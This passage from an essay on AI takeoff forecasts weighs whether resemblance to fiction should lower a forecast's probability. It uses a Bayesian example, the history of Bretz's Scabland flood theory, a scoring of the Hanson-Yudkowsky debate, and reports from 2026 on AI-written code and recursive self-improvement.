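The origin of a belief also matters when its holder chooses which arguments to present. An advocate who started with the conclusion might present ten sound arguments for it and leave out ten equally sound ones against it. Each argument would be as good as before, but their number would be weaker evidence for the conclusion. This is a fair worry about Yudkowsky, who kept expecting a rapid takeoff while changing his arguments for it. The remedy is to look for the missing arguments, which Hanson, Christiano and Thorstad have supplied at length. The worry applies equally to anyone who began with the feeling that history is always gradual and then went looking for growth curves.

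### How much the resemblance could count

The resemblance itself can also serve as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of true forecasts that resemble stories ÷ share of false forecasts that resemble stories)

Only the ratio matters. If true and false forecasts resemble stories equally often, the resemblance changes nothing, however striking it is.

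The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a forecast has a 20% chance of being true before anyone considers its plot, and that 50% of true forecasts and 75% of false ones resemble familiar stories. Out of 100 such forecasts:

| | Resemble a story | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 forecasts are true, and 70 of the 100 resemble a story. If 10 of those 70 are true, learning that a forecast resembles a story lowers its probability from 20% to about 14%, and learning that it doesn't raises it to 33%. Anyone who considers fast takeoff less likely because it resembles a film therefore has to consider forecasts without that resemblance more likely.

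Applying the discount twice lowers a 20% forecast to 10%, since odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 6 and then 1 to 9. This is an error unless the second resemblance is independent of the first. A reader might arrive at 20% after already marking the forecast down for sounding like *Terminator*, then read Brooks or Lee and mark it down again. A reader could also count the sudden awakening and the single villain as two separate warnings, although films usually feature them together.

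Resemblance to a story cannot by itself justify dismissing the forecast unless false forecasts resemble stories far more often than true ones do. If every false forecast resembled a story and half the true ones did, a 20% probability would fall only to 11%. For it to fall to 1%, false forecasts would have to resemble stories about 25 times as often as true ones, so at most 4% of true forecasts could resemble a story. That is hard to believe, given that novelists wrote about atomic bombs, Moon rockets and video calls before anyone built them.

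The ratio could even favour the forecast. Novelists borrow from scientists, as the makers of *2001* did from Good, and a well-founded idea might reach fiction more often than a bad one. If the two invented shares were swapped, the forecast's probability would rise from 20% to 27%.

Estimating the real shares would take a large collection of old forecasts whose outcomes we know. Raters who did not know the outcomes would compare each forecast only with fiction published before it, because later stories copy real events. A study would need about 58 true forecasts and 58 false ones to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 75%. That number is manageable, but the sample would be hard to trust because people remember old forecasts that were dramatic or came true, and newspapers print the dramatic ones. Raters would also know the outcomes of famous forecasts, such as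 the prediction that people would reach the Moon.

The raters would need a definition of resemblance too. Fast takeoff shares only some features of the film plot, so raters could reasonably disagree about whether it resembles one. And a ratio based on aircraft, medicines and telephones might not apply to AI takeoff, which has no close precedent. A sensible guess is that the true ratio is close to 1, but nobody has measured it.

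### A flood that sounded like Noah's

In a well-known case, geologists rejected a correct theory that resembled the story of Noah's flood. In 1923 J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, proposed that an immense flood had carved the Channeled Scabland, a maze of bare rock channels and dry waterfalls in eastern Washington State. He later estimated that the water had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river at one narrow point. Most geologists resisted the theory for decades.

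Popular accounts often attribute the resistance to Bretz's theory to its resemblance to the biblical flood. National Geographic (2017) says his "floods of quasi-Biblical proportions" offended a profession that had believed in gradual change since Charles Lyell's 1830 *Principles of Geology*. The same text appears in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How did the Channeled Scablands Form?*, which adds that catastrophes reminded geologists of when their predecessors had used them to support theology. The online textbook OpenGeology makes a similar connection to creationism. University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy* also mentions biblical catastrophism, but says Bretz's abrasive personality made colleagues reluctant to accept the theory.

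The most detailed history, *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008), reports no objections that mention Noah. It draws on conversations with Bretz and several of his contemporaries. At a meeting in Washington, DC, in January 1927, critics from the US Geological Survey raised physical objections. W. C. Alden doubted that the ice sheet could have melted fast enough, or that all the channels had formed at the same time. James Gilluly calculated that neither of the two sources Bretz had considered, a warmer climate and a volcano under the ice, could have supplied the water. G. R. Mansfield doubted that a flood could cut through basalt so quickly.

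These were good objections. Bretz could not adequately explain where the water had come from in 1927, and a geologist could reasonably have given his theory a low probability that evening. Alden, however, had never visited the area.

The lack of a known water source does not explain the whole delay. By 1928 Bretz had settled on Glacial Lake Missoula as the source. This ice-dammed lake in Montana held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water. At the flow rate Bretz had estimated, about 160 cubic kilometres a day, the lake would have emptied in less than two weeks. Yet ten years later Richard Foster Flint of Yale was still attributing part of the Scabland to "leisurely streams with normal discharge".

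Opinion began to change in 1940, when Joseph Pardee described giant ripples on the floor of the old lake, up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart. Only a sudden, violent drainage could have made them. Bretz returned to the Scabland in 1952 with new maps and excavations from an irrigation project, and the results persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

Baker blames the delay on an overly strict form of uniformitarianism, the rule that geologists should explain the past by causes they can observe today. The Bible may be an earlier cause. Baker (2023) writes in *J Harlen Bretz and the Cataclysmic Late Pleistocene Mega-Flooding Origin* that geologists a century before Bretz argued over whether rivers or great floods shaped the land, and that by his time they regarded the flood explanation as an anachronism. A geologist in 1927 could apply the rule that came out of that argument without thinking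 about the biblical flood.

Direct evidence for the biblical motive is thin. Wiggins, in *Bretz v. Noah*, thinks it is clearly one reason that gradual explanations prevailed, but concedes that the book he is discussing does not say so explicitly. According to *The evolution of creationism*, even conservative Christians generally accepted by the end of the nineteenth century that geology did not support a worldwide flood. But the Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution took place only eighteen months before the 1927 meeting, so geologists had some reason to keep their distance from Genesis. In his last published work, Bretz suggested that he might deserve credit for "reviving and demystifying legendary catastrophism", and the word "legendary" is the closest he comes to the popular explanation in Baker's account.

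The case shows quite clearly that a general preference for gradual explanations can delay a correct theory, but much less clearly that resemblance to a story delayed this one. The popular version, with its stubborn outsider and dogmatic elders, is also the more entertaining one, which may have helped it spread.

We can't infer from this case how often flood theories are true, either, because Bretz is famous for having been right. Flint had built part of his early reputation by refuting another glacial flood, which the Yale geologist James Dana had proposed in 1882 to explain landforms in the Connecticut valley. Both floods resembled Noah's about equally well. Field evidence supported only Bretz's, but anyone who relied on the resemblance would have accepted both or rejected both.

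Takeoff debaters have borrowed the vocabulary of this older argument. The philosopher William Whewell named the two schools of nineteenth-century geology "catastrophists" and "uniformitarians". According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano took over the "gradualist torch" from Hanson, and people on both sides sometimes call Yudkowsky's view catastrophist. The geological terms describe pace, but in AI "catastrophist" wrongly suggests that only one side expects a disaster. Christiano's *What failure looks like* is a gradualist's account of one. Geology doesn't favour either side, since ordinary rivers cut most canyons slowly but a sudden flood cut the Scabland.

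### Scoring the 2008 debate

Readers who have compared the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate with later events disagree about who did better, partly because its hundreds of pages contain few predictions clear enough to mark right or wrong.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand, and thought it reasonable that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Today's systems learn from data instead. He also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. Yudkowsky dismissed large, simple neural networks and underrated computing power, but modern AI consists of such networks running on enormous amounts of computing power.

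Language models depend on a vast stock of human writing, which supports Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, but they learn from it by a simple, general method, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. People still disagree over whether GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small refinements or mainly through more computing power.

None of this settles what happens when AI takes over AI research, which was the point of the debate. But it is a small reason to be wary of judging forecasts by their resemblance to stories. Hanson was the gradualist, and Alexander describes Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds as "science-fiction-esque". A reader in 2008 who discounted whatever sounded like science fiction would have discounted the case for a slow takeoff too.

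### What has happened by late 2026

In August 2024 Lee expected AI to write 80 to 95 percent of the code for new models before long, with no decisive moment marking the change. This forecast has largely held up. By October 2026 AI agents were writing most of Google's production code and fixing errors in it, according to a Google safety report quoted in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. People still had to review changes before the code went in.

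This is what Lee and Christiano would expect at this stage. But Lee also claimed that progress would not jump even when AI took over the rest of the work, and that claim remains untested because people still do some of it. Most believers in fast takeoff expect the explosion to begin only after humans stop doing that work. In *AI 2027*, for example, AIs do all the company's coding months before they surpass human researchers.

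Google's leaders have also begun to speak of recursive self-improvement. Discussing how Google built its Gemini 4 model Argon, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on that loop, with researchers and models building the next version together, 凤凰网 reported. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI now helps to design models, generate training data and fix errors, but that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to say the loop runs on its own.

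These remarks do not show whether AI ability is growing faster, or by how much. Kavukcuoglu was partly explaining a faster release schedule (four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks), and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI might also help a lot without speeding up progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Thorstad argues, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying that extra effort. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is compatible with slow takeoff, fast takeoff or none.

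In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested AI agents for the research group Epoch AI on a harder task than coding. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. So AI could write most of a leading company's code and still fall far short of inventing an important new method by itself. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can call that kind of invention the last missing piece, while someone who expects a slow one can point out that the last part of a problem tends to be hard.

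If that piece did fall into place, the effects could be sudden even though AI had been improving steadily. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, so a sudden effect on the world does not show that the technology changed suddenly.

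Gladstone AI interviewed researchers, mostly from firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, for an October 2026 report. The researchers expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, 凤凰网 reported. Their forecast covers when the process will start, not how fast it will go. Brin said that Google was already starting, so people in the industry probably use "recursive self-improvement" for different things.

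Much of the 2026 record therefore fits both views. The observations that would separate them mostly lie ahead:

| Observation | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code at a leading company | Likely beforehand | Likely | Yes, at Google |
| AI invents training methods as good as recent human ones, without help | Likely shortly before the rapid phase | Likely, well before superintelligence | Not in Epoch AI's test |
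| AI helps researchers build its successors | Possible, but only beforehand | Likely for some years | Yes, at Google |
| Progress becomes many times faster within months of AI taking over all research | Likely | Unlikely | AI has not taken over all research |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Unlikely | Likely | Neither has happened |

The third row counts a little against the most extreme version of fast takeoff, in which an obscure project surprises a world that has barely noticed AI. It hardly counts against a takeoff of several months at a large company. The last row will become more informative with time. If AI matched the best researchers in most fields while the world economy still grew at a few percent a year, that would be strong evidence against the slow view, because its four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Slow adoption could explain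 part of the gap, but the prediction is about output, so this explanation would not make it correct.

The fourth row is the most direct test, but outsiders may have trouble applying it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR used inside access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. Even with full access, both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret that evidence.
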